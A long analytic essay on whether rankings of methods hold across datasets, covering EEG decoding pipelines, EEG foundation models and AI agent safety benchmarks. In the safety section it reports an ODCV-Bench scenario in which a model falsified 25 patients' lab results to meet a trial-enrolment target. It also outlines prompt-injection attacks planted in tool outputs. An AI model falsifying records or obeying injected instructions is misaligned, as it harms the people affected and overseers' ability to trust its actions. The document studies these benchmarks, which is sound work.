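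Even among tangent-space pipelines, the best one varies by dataset. One version adds time-delayed copies of the signals to the covariance matrix, and it has the best average score for telling right hand from feet. On left/right imagery, it beats the leading ordinary version on all four datasets with 30 electrodes or fewer but loses on all six with 60 or more. The number of electrodes may not be the reason, because the study searched fewer settings for this pipeline on those six datasets to save computing time.

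Kendall's W measures how consistent a ranking is across datasets. For the five pipelines in the table, W is 0.48, which corresponds to a mean Spearman correlation of 0.42 between datasets. Most of this agreement comes from the two ends of the ranking. Tangent space is first on seven datasets, and log-variance is fourth or fifth on nine. For the three pipelines in between, CSP, filter-bank CSP and ShallowConvNet, W is only 0.13. Leaving out the two steadiest pipelines was bound to lower W, but 0.13 is barely above the 0.10 that ten unrelated rankings would average. How these three rank on one dataset is therefore very little help in choosing between them for another.

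### Does each person have a best pipeline?

An average over a dataset can also hide differences between people. Chevallier and colleagues ranked 16 pipelines separately in every session of the hand/feet datasets. The version with time-delayed signals rarely fell below seventh place, but ShallowConvNet reached the top three in several sessions despite having a lower average than the CSP pipelines.

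Three newer papers examine this in much more detail: *Rethinking Generalized BCIs* (Barbaste, Oullier and Vasques, 2025), *Average Rankings Mask Per-Subject Optimality* (Vasques, Barbaste and Oullier, 2026) and *Subject-Level Heterogeneity in EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (Vasques, Barbaste and Oullier, 2026). They should count as one body of evidence because the same three people wrote them using the same three datasets (Physionet, Cho 2017 and Zhou 2016). Both MOABB studies also include all three datasets.

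*Average Rankings* describes 1,056 configurations and more than 340,000 fits of a model to a participant. *Rethinking Generalized BCIs* reports more than 340,000 unique configurations, but this is probably also a count of fits. A configuration combines a type of feature, a way of rescaling it and a classifier. The features include CSP, tangent space and several "nonlinear descriptors", which measure how irregular a signal is.

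CSP and tangent space were the best types of feature overall, but their order varied. In *Subject-Level Heterogeneity*, tangent space leads on Cho 2017 with a mean accuracy of 0.71, against 0.67 for CSP. The two are level on Physionet at about 0.60, and CSP leads on Zhou 2016 by 0.83 to 0.76. Neither lead is strong evidence of a reversal between datasets. The tangent-space figure for Cho 2017 averages only 16 configurations, while the CSP figure averages 88. When Vasques and colleagues compared each person's best configuration of each type, the two types didn't differ significantly on either of the larger datasets. Zhou 2016 has the same four subjects in the MOABB study, where CSP and tangent space scored almost the same (0.932 and 0.934). The two studies analysed the trials differently. For example, Vasques and colleagues used 1.4 seconds of each trial and the MOABB study used five, so the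 CSP lead on Zhou 2016 may have more to do with the analysis than with the dataset.

The best pipeline also differs from person to person. On Physionet, Vasques and colleagues report in *Average Rankings* that the best single pipeline was optimal for only 35% of participants. Nonlinear descriptors, which do badly on average, were best for about a third. Matching the pipeline to the person raised accuracy by about seven percentage points over using the best single pipeline for everyone. *Subject-Level Heterogeneity* found even less agreement, with 93 different winning pipelines among Physionet's 109 participants and 42 among the 52 in Cho 2017.

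These figures can't all describe the same comparison. If 93 pipelines each win for at least one of 109 people, none can win for more than 17 of them (16%), unless a tie counts as a win for more than one pipeline. The 35% probably comes from a coarser grouping, such as one pipeline for each type of feature.

A bigger problem is that Vasques and colleagues, in *Subject-Level Heterogeneity*, choose each person's best pipeline using the same test scores they report. A Physionet participant has only about 45 trials, so a single trial changes accuracy by about two points, and some of the hundreds of pipelines will score well by luck. Ties are also likely with so few trials, and 21 of the 109 participants had a tie for first place. If the seven-point gain in *Average Rankings* also depends on choosing pipelines in hindsight, it is an upper limit on what a real user could expect.

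A rough calculation shows how much luck could matter. If 12 pipelines are equally good for a person, with a true accuracy of 60%, and their chance errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they share the same trials, the best of the 12 will look about five points better than average over 45 trials through luck alone. With 200 trials and a true accuracy of 70%, as in Cho 2017, it will look about 2.4 points better. In a similar test, Vasques and colleagues used some of the participants to put together sets of 12 promising pipelines, then picked the best of the 12 in hindsight for each of the others. This gained 7 to 8 points over a single fixed pipeline on Physionet and about 2 on Cho 2017. Luck could therefore explain the whole gain on Cho 2017 and much of the gain on Physionet, but this depends on the correlation, which is a guess.

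Agreement between participants shows the same contrast. *Subject-Level Heterogeneity* reports Friedman tests, which check whether some of the six feature types rank consistently higher than others across participants. The results can be converted into Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings. W is 0.38 on Cho 2017 and 0.04 on Physionet, so the mean correlation between two participants' rankings is 0.37 on Cho 2017 and 0.03 on Physionet. Physionet's participants may be more varied, but noisier scores would also lower agreement, even if every participant had the same true ranking.

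The missing experiment is to choose a pipeline for each person from some of their trials and score it on others, preferably from another day. Vasques and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a way to select a pipeline for a new user. It is reasonable to believe that different pipelines suit different people, but the size of the benefit from personalising the choice will remain very uncertain until someone runs this experiment.

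### Are foundation models better?

An EEG foundation model is a large neural network that researchers first train on many recordings, often by hiding parts of the signal and making the network reconstruct them, and then adapt to a particular task. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the network's weights using labelled trials from the new dataset. Linear probing keeps the weights frozen and trains only a linear classifier on the network's output. If pre-training captures something general about brain signals, one model might do well on every dataset, and the choice of pipeline would matter much less.

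*Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares these models with smaller networks and with classical decoders that use no neural network. The benchmark covers eight foundation models and 11 tasks from ten datasets, according to a table of earlier work in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Its six protocols range from decoding a whole population with plenty of labelled data to adapting with very little.

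Fully fine-tuned foundation models did well when there was plenty of data from many people. With little data, they often failed to significantly outperform compact networks or even the classical decoders. Linear probing was weak throughout. Yang and colleagues also found that performance varied greatly from task to task, and that larger networks were not clearly better. One of the models was their own, and Yang's *Scaling EEG foundation models on VSC* reports that its large version had the best average rank. That ranking is weaker evidence than the disappointing results, because a team knows best how to get good results from its own model and had no reason to want bad ones.

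Whether a model is a foundation model is a poor guide to its accuracy, as results on a familiar dataset show. *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) tested four foundation models and four ordinary networks on the recordings that MOABB calls BNCI 2014-001. These cover four kinds of imagery, so guessing scores 25%. The best foundation model reached 55% and the best ordinary network 48%, but that network beat the other three foundation models, one of which scored 26%. The ranking among foundation models also changes from test to test. In one set of results in *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), BIOT beats LaBraM by 62 to 36 on one test and loses by 49 to 84 on another.

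Several other comparisons have found limited benefits from foundation models. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (Lee, Barmpas and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models for tasks that included memory and sleep staging, and its abstract reports an improvement of only 0.5% over traditional deep networks. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) compared four foundation models with five ordinary ones on three datasets and found that properly tuned ordinary models could match or beat the foundation models with far fewer parameters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) benchmarked twelve models and found that specialised networks trained from scratch sometimes outperformed foundation models.

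The largest of these comparisons by number of models is more favourable to foundation models. Chen and colleagues ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 30 foundation models and 25 task-specific ones, on 57 tasks from 23 datasets. They left out results where a model's pre-training data overlapped with the test dataset. The foundation models outperformed the task-specific ones on most tasks. When they trained the same network designs with and without pre-training, pre-training helped, and it helped more when there were more labelled trials for fine-tuning. One design kept improving as it was pre-trained on more data, but bigger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

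This contradicts the results of Yang and colleagues less than it seems to. Both groups found foundation models strongest when labelled data are plentiful. All but one of the 25 task-specific models in the larger study are deep networks, so it can't show whether foundation models beat a good range of classical decoders, which were surprisingly strong rivals when data were scarce. Truong, Kokate and colleagues (2026) warn that results for foundation models are hard to compare because studies prepare signals, split data and fine-tune models in different ways.

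On present evidence, a foundation model is worth trying for a project with many labelled trials from many people, but tangent space is still the safer first choice for a single new user with a few minutes of calibration data.

### Using a trained decoder on new data

All the rankings above allow some training on the new dataset. Trained-model transfer is a harder test, and there is much less evidence about it. One practical obstacle is that a CSP filter has one weight for each electrode. A filter from a 22-electrode headset therefore can't run on three electrodes, and even two 64-electrode headsets may place them differently. Chen and colleagues found that, in most of the electrode layouts they tried, foundation models that accept any layout performed better than those that require a fixed one.

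Linear probing is fairly close to a test of trained-model transfer, since most of the network stays frozen. It is still an easier test than running a fully frozen decoder, because the final classifier learns from labelled trials in the new dataset. If frozen networks do poorly with this help, they would probably do worse without it.

Chevallier and colleagues say that MOABB supports tests across sessions and across subjects, but that the field has no benchmark for transfer across datasets. They are still optimistic about such transfer. They say recent deep-learning work has performed remarkably well across datasets, especially in motor imagery, and cite the 2021 BEETL competition, which aimed to advance decoding across people and dissimilar datasets. Vasques and colleagues describe the loss of performance across people and datasets as a major, recurring challenge. Both groups could be right,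 since a method may transfer much better than its rivals and still do worse than a decoder trained on the new data. Without a shared benchmark, researchers can't tell which methods transfer best in general.

The 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge tested transfer on a large scale, but within one collection of recordings. It used EEG from more than 3,000 participants who did six cognitive tasks. Teams predicted how quickly people responded in a visual task in one part of the contest and a measure of their mental health in the other. According to Yang, whose team won the first part with a pre-trained model, the winning score was 0.887 (lower is better), and no other team among more than 1,000 scored below 0.90. Yang doesn't name the metric or give a baseline, so it is hard to tell how useful the predictions were. The combined entry from Yang's university ranked third over both parts, but a different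 group there had built a smaller model for the second part, so this doesn't show that one model's rank changed between tasks. The contest also doesn't show how any of the entries would do on recordings from another laboratory.

### Which orderings persist

BCI research now supports a few broad rankings of decoders that are trained and tested within one session. Tangent-space pipelines are usually at least as good as CSP, and CSP usually beats channel log-variance unless there are very many electrodes. Neural networks rank higher with more training data. These rankings are based on averages over many datasets and are good enough for choosing what to try first.

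Finer rankings change from one dataset to the next, sometimes for reasons that researchers could have predicted from the number of trials or electrodes. They can also change between tasks on the same equipment. On Physionet, ShallowConvNet nearly matches CSP at telling left hand from right (0.65 and 0.66) but is far behind at telling right hand from feet (0.75 and 0.86). The best pipeline probably varies from person to person too, though current studies can't separate real differences from luck very well.

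Even the broad orderings may not hold in everyday use. Chevallier and colleagues shuffled the trials within each session before splitting them, so their pipelines could learn from trials recorded after the ones they had to decode. They warn that this ignores how EEG drifts over time, and that some classifiers that do well in such a test fail when a person uses the device.

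## The view that a safety ranking belongs to its benchmark

Which brain decoder performs best often depends on the dataset, and some people who study safety tests have reached a similar conclusion about AI models. On this view, "model A is safer than model B" is incomplete, like "Leeds is nearer than York", which is neither true nor false until someone says nearer to what. The complete statement is "A scores as safer than B on benchmark C", and replacing C with another benchmark may make it false.

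This view needs evidence that the order of the models changes between benchmarks and stays fairly steady within each one. If the order changed every time someone ran the same test, the ranking would just be noise. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, the source of the W of 0.10 discussed earlier, offers some evidence for both claims.

### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

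The paper's four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk: misuse by the user, attacks hidden in the data an agent reads, and misconduct by the agent itself.

- **AgentHarm** tests misuse. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 openly malicious tasks, such as finding a passport forger on the dark web and emailing an order. A checklist, made up mostly of fixed rules, gives points for the steps the agent completes.
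- **AgentDojo** gives the agent harmless jobs in areas such as banking and travel, but an attacker has planted instructions in the text that the agent's tools return. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 tasks and 629 test cases.
- **InjecAgent** also tests prompt injection and counts how often the agent uses the tool the attacker wants it to use.
- **ODCV-Bench** tests misconduct under pressure. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put agents in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule helps to meet a target. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model rewrote the lab results of the other 25 patients on file.

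The researchers ran 50 AgentHarm tasks, up to 250 AgentDojo attacks and 50 InjecAgent attacks on each model, and took the ODCV-Bench scores from that benchmark's published results. A higher score means the model is less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
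| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 has the worst score on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on ODCV-Bench but ties for the worst on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick is by far the worst on InjecAgent and second best on ODCV-Bench. (It has no AgentHarm score because of technical limits on access to the model.)

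The reversal between Grok and Claude is too large to blame on the chance selection of test items, because their 95% intervals don't overlap on AgentHarm, AgentDojo or ODCV-Bench. Smaller reversals are also common. In 46 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models with complete data, each model beats the other on at least one benchmark, though often by a tiny margin.

The W of 0.10, calculated from these 11 models, is below the 0.25 that unrelated rankings would average, and it corresponds to a mean pairwise correlation of −0.2. None of the six pairs of benchmarks has a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests.

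The figure of −0.2 is only rough, because InjecAgent hardly ranks these models: ten of the 11 tie at zero. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing an average rank and the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19 and a mean correlation close to zero, so the benchmarks look unrelated rather than slightly opposed. W is still below 0.25, so the conclusion doesn't change.

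Rankings within a benchmark are much steadier. AgentDojo has several simulated workplaces, and the four that most models completed rank the models similarly, with Kendall's tau between 0.76 and 0.92. ODCV-Bench has two versions of each scenario, one in which the agent is ordered to reach a target and one in which the target is only made attractive. Li and colleagues report scores for a slightly newer set of twelve models, and the Spearman correlation between the two versions in those scores is about 0.85. The view predicts this pattern, in which a model's rank carries over to new items from the same benchmark but not to another benchmark.

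### A doubt about one column

The AgentDojo scores are odd, however. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every InjecAgent attack, yet almost every AgentDojo attack apparently succeeded against them. The researchers attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones, and cite the agreement between workplaces as confirmation.

The workplaces would still agree with one another if the whole attack-success column were reversed. The researchers calculate attack success as one minus a "security" score, so misreading the direction of that score would reverse the column. Reversing the reported column would raise W to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), and the four benchmarks would then agree fairly well. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but it would be unwise to rest the case for this view on one column.

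*Safety, or Just Capability?* also supports this view, without relying on AgentDojo. It compares 18 somewhat older models, and their rankings also differ between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm and the second least safe on InjecAgent. Across all 18 models, the published scores on those two benchmarks have a Spearman correlation of about −0.2. With only 11 and 18 models, neither study can rule out a modest positive correlation, but neither gives a buyer any reason to substitute one of these scores for another.

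### Twenty-six small models on five suites

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. They used five suites and more than 740,000 model-prompt pairs. AirBench takes its prompts from regulations and company policies, SALAD-Bench covers a broad range of unsafe behaviour, HarmBench contains harmful requests, and Simple Safety Tests has 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts. The fifth suite, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias.

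For the first four suites, a harmful answer scores 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5. Shaik and colleagues found that the rankings varied substantially across AirBench, SALAD-Bench and HarmBench. Their published averages give these ranks for five of the models, with 1 as the safest:

| Model | AirBench | SALAD-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 1 | 8 | 12 (tied) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 6 | 1 |
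| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 | 24 | 16 (tied) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 23 | 7 |

Three of the four suites each have a different winner, and a Llama 3.2 model leads on the fourth, Simple Safety Tests. The choice of "safest small model" therefore depends on the suite. OLMo 2 1B ranks fourth on AirBench but 24th on SALAD-Bench.

Still, these rankings are related. Across all 26 models, the Spearman correlation is about 0.7 between AirBench and HarmBench, 0.6 between HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and 0.3 between AirBench and SALAD-Bench. Kendall's W is about 0.69, while three unrelated rankings would average 0.33. Qwen 2.5 1.5B is in the top three on all three suites, so the claim that it is among the safer small models at handling harmful requests doesn't depend on which suite is used. This study therefore supports only a weaker version of the view. Leaving out the benchmark's name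 loses important information, but a model's rank on one suite helps predict its rank on another.

Shaik and colleagues also set two conditions for a benchmark to be useful for making decisions. The first is effectiveness, which means the labels should separate harmful answers from safe ones and leave few ambiguous. The second is consistency, which means suites that test the same or similar aspects of safety should give scores and rankings that agree.

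Simple Safety Tests comes closest to meeting the first condition. In a comparison of 16 of the models, a GPT-4o judge labelled only 6% of the answers on that suite ambiguous, against 55% on HarmBench. AirBench and SALAD-Bench also produced many ambiguous labels. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, ranks fifth on AirBench even though only 24% of its answers were labelled safe. Another 69% were labelled ambiguous and earned half a point each. BBQ scores accuracy, so it has no ambiguous label. Shaik and colleagues describe the rankings on BBQ and Simple Safety Tests as more stable.

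No suite can meet the second condition on its own, because consistency is a relation between suites. AirBench and SALAD-Bench have poor consistency with each other. Simple Safety Tests gives clear labels, but its designers intended it as a quick minimum check. A model could do very well on its 100 obviously unsafe prompts and still fail on requests that are harder to recognise.

### One task in brain decoding, several risks in AI safety

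The nearest parallel from brain decoding is filter-bank CSP, which beat plain CSP on two competition datasets and lost to it on Physionet. Because the ranking changed with the dataset, a claim that filter-bank CSP decodes better than plain CSP should name the dataset. Likewise, a company that calls Grok 4.20 safer than Claude Opus 4.6 based only on AgentDojo should name that benchmark.

But the parallel is limited, because the four agent benchmarks pose different problems. The twelve datasets that Jayaram and Barachant used all posed essentially one problem, so it was surprising when a method that solved it better on one dataset solved it worse on another. An agent, however, may refuse to order a forged passport and still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

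The fairest comparison with the BCI result would use several benchmarks for the same risk. The consistency check includes only one such pair, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and the models score almost the same on InjecAgent. The small-model suites come closer, because four of the five test how a model answers unsafe prompts. The three with published scores for every model agree moderately well, which suggests that the agent benchmarks disagree partly because they test different risks.

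People who hold this view can accept all of this and reply that the results are still presented and read under the single name "safety". *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), for instance, describes its range of scores, from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, as a wide "safety spread". *Safety, or Just Capability?* starts with a developer who compares candidate models on a single safety score. That developer may never learn that the score covers prompt injection but not misuse.

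Regulators add to the demand for such numbers. Shaik and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST both call for evidence about how AI systems perform, but neither prescribes a particular benchmark. If a buyer or regulator asks only for "a safety benchmark", a company can choose the one on which its model looks best. Based on the consistency check's figures, the maker of Grok 4.20 could truthfully advertise it as the safest of twelve models by citing only one of the four benchmarks.

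This reply is persuasive as an argument about reporting, but it doesn't show that safety rankings never generalize, and the small-model results suggest that they sometimes do. Anyone who reports a safety ranking without naming its benchmark should have to show that the ranking generalizes, because the assumption that one safety score can stand in for another did badly in both agent studies.

Some benchmark designers already limit their claims in this way. Li and colleagues write that ODCV-Bench can be used to compare models on its own scenarios, but not to certify their general safety or estimate how often incidents will happen in real use.

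Naming the benchmark may not be enough to interpret a safety score. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports that the model refuses most AgentHarm requests, which is hard to reconcile with its unsafe score of 0.74 in the consistency check. The two tests may have used different model versions, instructions or scoring methods. *Safety, or Just Capability?* recommends reporting a safety score together with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were compared. Following this advice, one could report that on 50 public AgentHarm tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe score of 0.06 and Grok 4.20 had one of 0.74.

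## The view that a few shared traits lie behind safety scores

Some researchers suppose that each model has a position on a few latent traits, which they cannot observe directly but can estimate from the model's answers to safety benchmarks. Scores and ranks may change from test to test while those positions stay roughly the same. Most teachers think about maths exams in a similar way. Two exams rarely rank a class in exactly the same order, but teachers assume that both measure the same ability with some error.

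If this view is right, a buyer could measure a model's traits with a few tests and predict its rank on many others. The benchmarks would have to fall into a few groups, with similar model rankings within each group. These groups would also have to reflect how the models behave, not just how the benchmarks are scored or how capable the models are in general.

### Image classifiers that kept their order

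The best-known precedent comes from image recognition. For most of the 2010s, researchers judged image classifiers by their accuracy on one fixed set of photos from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to check whether the gains in accuracy were real. They took 10,000 photos from Flickr, the original source, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They ran the existing classifiers on both sets.

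| Classifier | Accuracy, old photos | Accuracy, new photos | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed. A straight line describes the relation well:

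new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A lead of 10 points on the old photos therefore became a lead of about 11 on the new ones. The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. They should have lost the most if researchers had merely been fitting their classifiers to the old photos, because they came after years of such tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were probably a little harder.

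This is a fairly easy test of whether rankings carry over, because both sets have the same categories and source. It is more like comparing AgentDojo's simulated workplaces with each other than comparing two separate benchmarks.

For a much harsher test, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet's training set but deliberately unlike it. None of its 1,000 categories is in ImageNet. Software chose the images from the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a classifier can tell which one an image came from 97% of the time. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022).

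Accuracies on the new dataset ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both. There are 362,880 possible orders, so the match wasn't luck. The sizes of the improvements were also consistent. Salaudeen and Hardt divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's, and the ratios on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

This is method transfer in the same sense as in the brain-decoding studies, since Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design afresh on the new data. One likely reason image classifiers kept their order when decoding pipelines often didn't is that the researchers picked milestones from a decade of progress, and large gaps separate many of them. Designs with similar performance can still swap places. When the researchers blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2,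 the usual winner, on both datasets.

The amount of data probably matters too. The new dataset has about a million images, while a BCI pipeline may have to learn from a few dozen trials. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which rankings did not fully carry over to smaller, older image datasets, although accuracy there still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet. This pattern is closer to brain decoding, where Riemannian methods usually lead in pooled results but the order below them changes.

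### Giving every language model the same preparation

Language models are harder to rank consistently. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 open models on 24 benchmarks of skills such as reading, common sense, maths and medical knowledge. Kendall's tau between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, so on average two benchmarks put about 76% of the pairs of models in the same order. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks of the same skill: tau averaged 0.54 among tests of language understanding and was 0.55 between the two maths tests.

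Unequal preparation could be the cause. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out that developers increasingly train models on material resembling well-known tests. This isn't cheating, because the material doesn't contain the test questions. But one model may then outscore another only because it was trained on more of this material.

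To even this out, Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same practice by fine-tuning it on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it on that benchmark. Doing this for all 24 benchmarks took 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means that about 88% of pairs of models were in the same order, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, rose the most, with its average agreement with the other benchmarks going from 0.23 to 0.74.

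They also looked for the single weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounted for 70% of the variation before the extra training and 86% afterwards (93% among the Qwen models alone). The sum rises with the amount of computation used in a model's original training, so it probably represents something like general capability.

Two other papers extend the idea. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models without a benchmark's training data, and reports a similar improvement in agreement between two maths tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers, and proves that with current benchmarks the game sometimes has no stable outcome. If the tester tunes every model before testing it, then under mild conditions there is exactly one stable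 outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

For safety, this evidence is encouraging but indirect. None of the 24 benchmarks tests safety, and no model in the experiment had more than 14 billion parameters. Training a model on a safety test first is also a problem, because most models could probably learn to refuse a particular kind of request. The result would show how easily a model learns to behave safely, but a buyer wants to know how the released model behaves. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready for use.

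Still, in their experiment, much of the disagreement between benchmark rankings disappeared once the models had practised, although the test questions were the same as before. A difference in rankings therefore doesn't by itself show that two benchmarks measure different abilities. Unequal preparation can't explain the BCI reversals, however, because every pipeline in those studies had already trained on the dataset it was tested on.

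### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for shared traits in safety scores directly. Item response theory (IRT) is a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. It estimates the ability of the people taking an exam and the properties of its questions at the same time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treated language models as the exam-takers and used the "two-parameter" formula:

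P(model m passes item j) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

- **θₘ** (theta) is the latent ability of model m.
- **bⱼ** is the difficulty of item j, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing.
- **aⱼ** is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.
- **σ** (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

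A model passes an item by giving the kind of answer the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. For an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 1 passes 88% of the time and a model with ability −1 passes 12% of the time. For an item with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so it separates the two models much less. A plain pass rate counts both items equally, but the IRT estimate gives more weight to the item with higher discrimination.

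The researchers collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They used each benchmark's prescribed scorer and fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight abilities, one per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a smaller number of traits that would reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities.

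Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three traits, which together explained 77% of the variation between models. One trait explained 47%, and two explained 69%. The one-trait solution fitted very badly, with an error index of 0.32, when a close fit would be below 0.06. On another index, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, the two-trait solution scored 0.88 and the three-trait solution scored 0.97.

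| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | language model | refusal strictness (reversed) |
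| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | trained text-similarity model | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | trained classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | contextual harm | string matching | contextual harm |

The best evidence for this view comes from the first trait, refusal strictness. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, although different teams wrote the benchmarks and different scorers grade the responses. How models rank on one therefore predicts their order on the other quite well.

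Both benchmarks also correlate strongly and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), which scores models higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The structure is still stable, because a model that ranks high on HarmBench can be predicted to rank lower on OR-Bench-Hard. But models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so it would be a mistake to call the shared trait "safety".

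Averaging the benchmarks partly hides changes in strictness, because a model that becomes stricter scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 well-chosen items to estimate how models rank on the plain average of these three benchmarks, and their estimate had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, so that all three scores measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. They say that the eight benchmarks are not interchangeable measures of one safety property.

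The table makes the number of traits look more certain than it is. When the researchers fitted traits directly to the individual items, without first calculating an ability for each benchmark, two traits did better than three on one common criterion for choosing between statistical models. They treat "at least two" as the firm result. The 134 models also provide less evidence than 134 unrelated models would, because models from the same family often share training data and methods. Of the 192 models the study started with, 36 are from Alibaba, mostly from the Qwen family.

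### Traits of the models, or of the scorers?

AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, yet in the table it shares a trait with Health-ORSC instead. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that rely on string matching.

This could easily produce a trait unrelated to contextual harm. Suppose one model refuses with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", while another declines by steering the user toward safer advice. A scorer that searches for stock phrases will credit the first model and may miss the second on both benchmarks. The two sets of scores would then be correlated even if the models were equally careful. The actual correlation is 0.58, and differences in phrasing might account for much of it.

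The three traits may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks behind refusal strictness use a language model as the scorer. The two behind truthfulness use smaller trained models, one a classifier and the other a text-similarity model, and the two behind contextual harm use string matching. A random division of the eight benchmarks into one group of four and two pairs would have a 1 in 210 chance of matching this grouping by scorer. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the choice to treat the classifier and the text-similarity model as one type of scorer was made after seeing the result.

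Refusal strictness is the trait least open to this suspicion. Its benchmarks test similar content, and their negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard is expected if some models refuse more readily than others. A judge that mistook helpful answers for refusals could shift scores in the same directions, but it would have to make many mistakes to produce correlations this strong. Truthfulness is less convincing, since it is hard to see why a test of harmful requests like Do-Not-Answer should be grouped with TruthfulQA. "Contextual harm" is the least convincing of the three.

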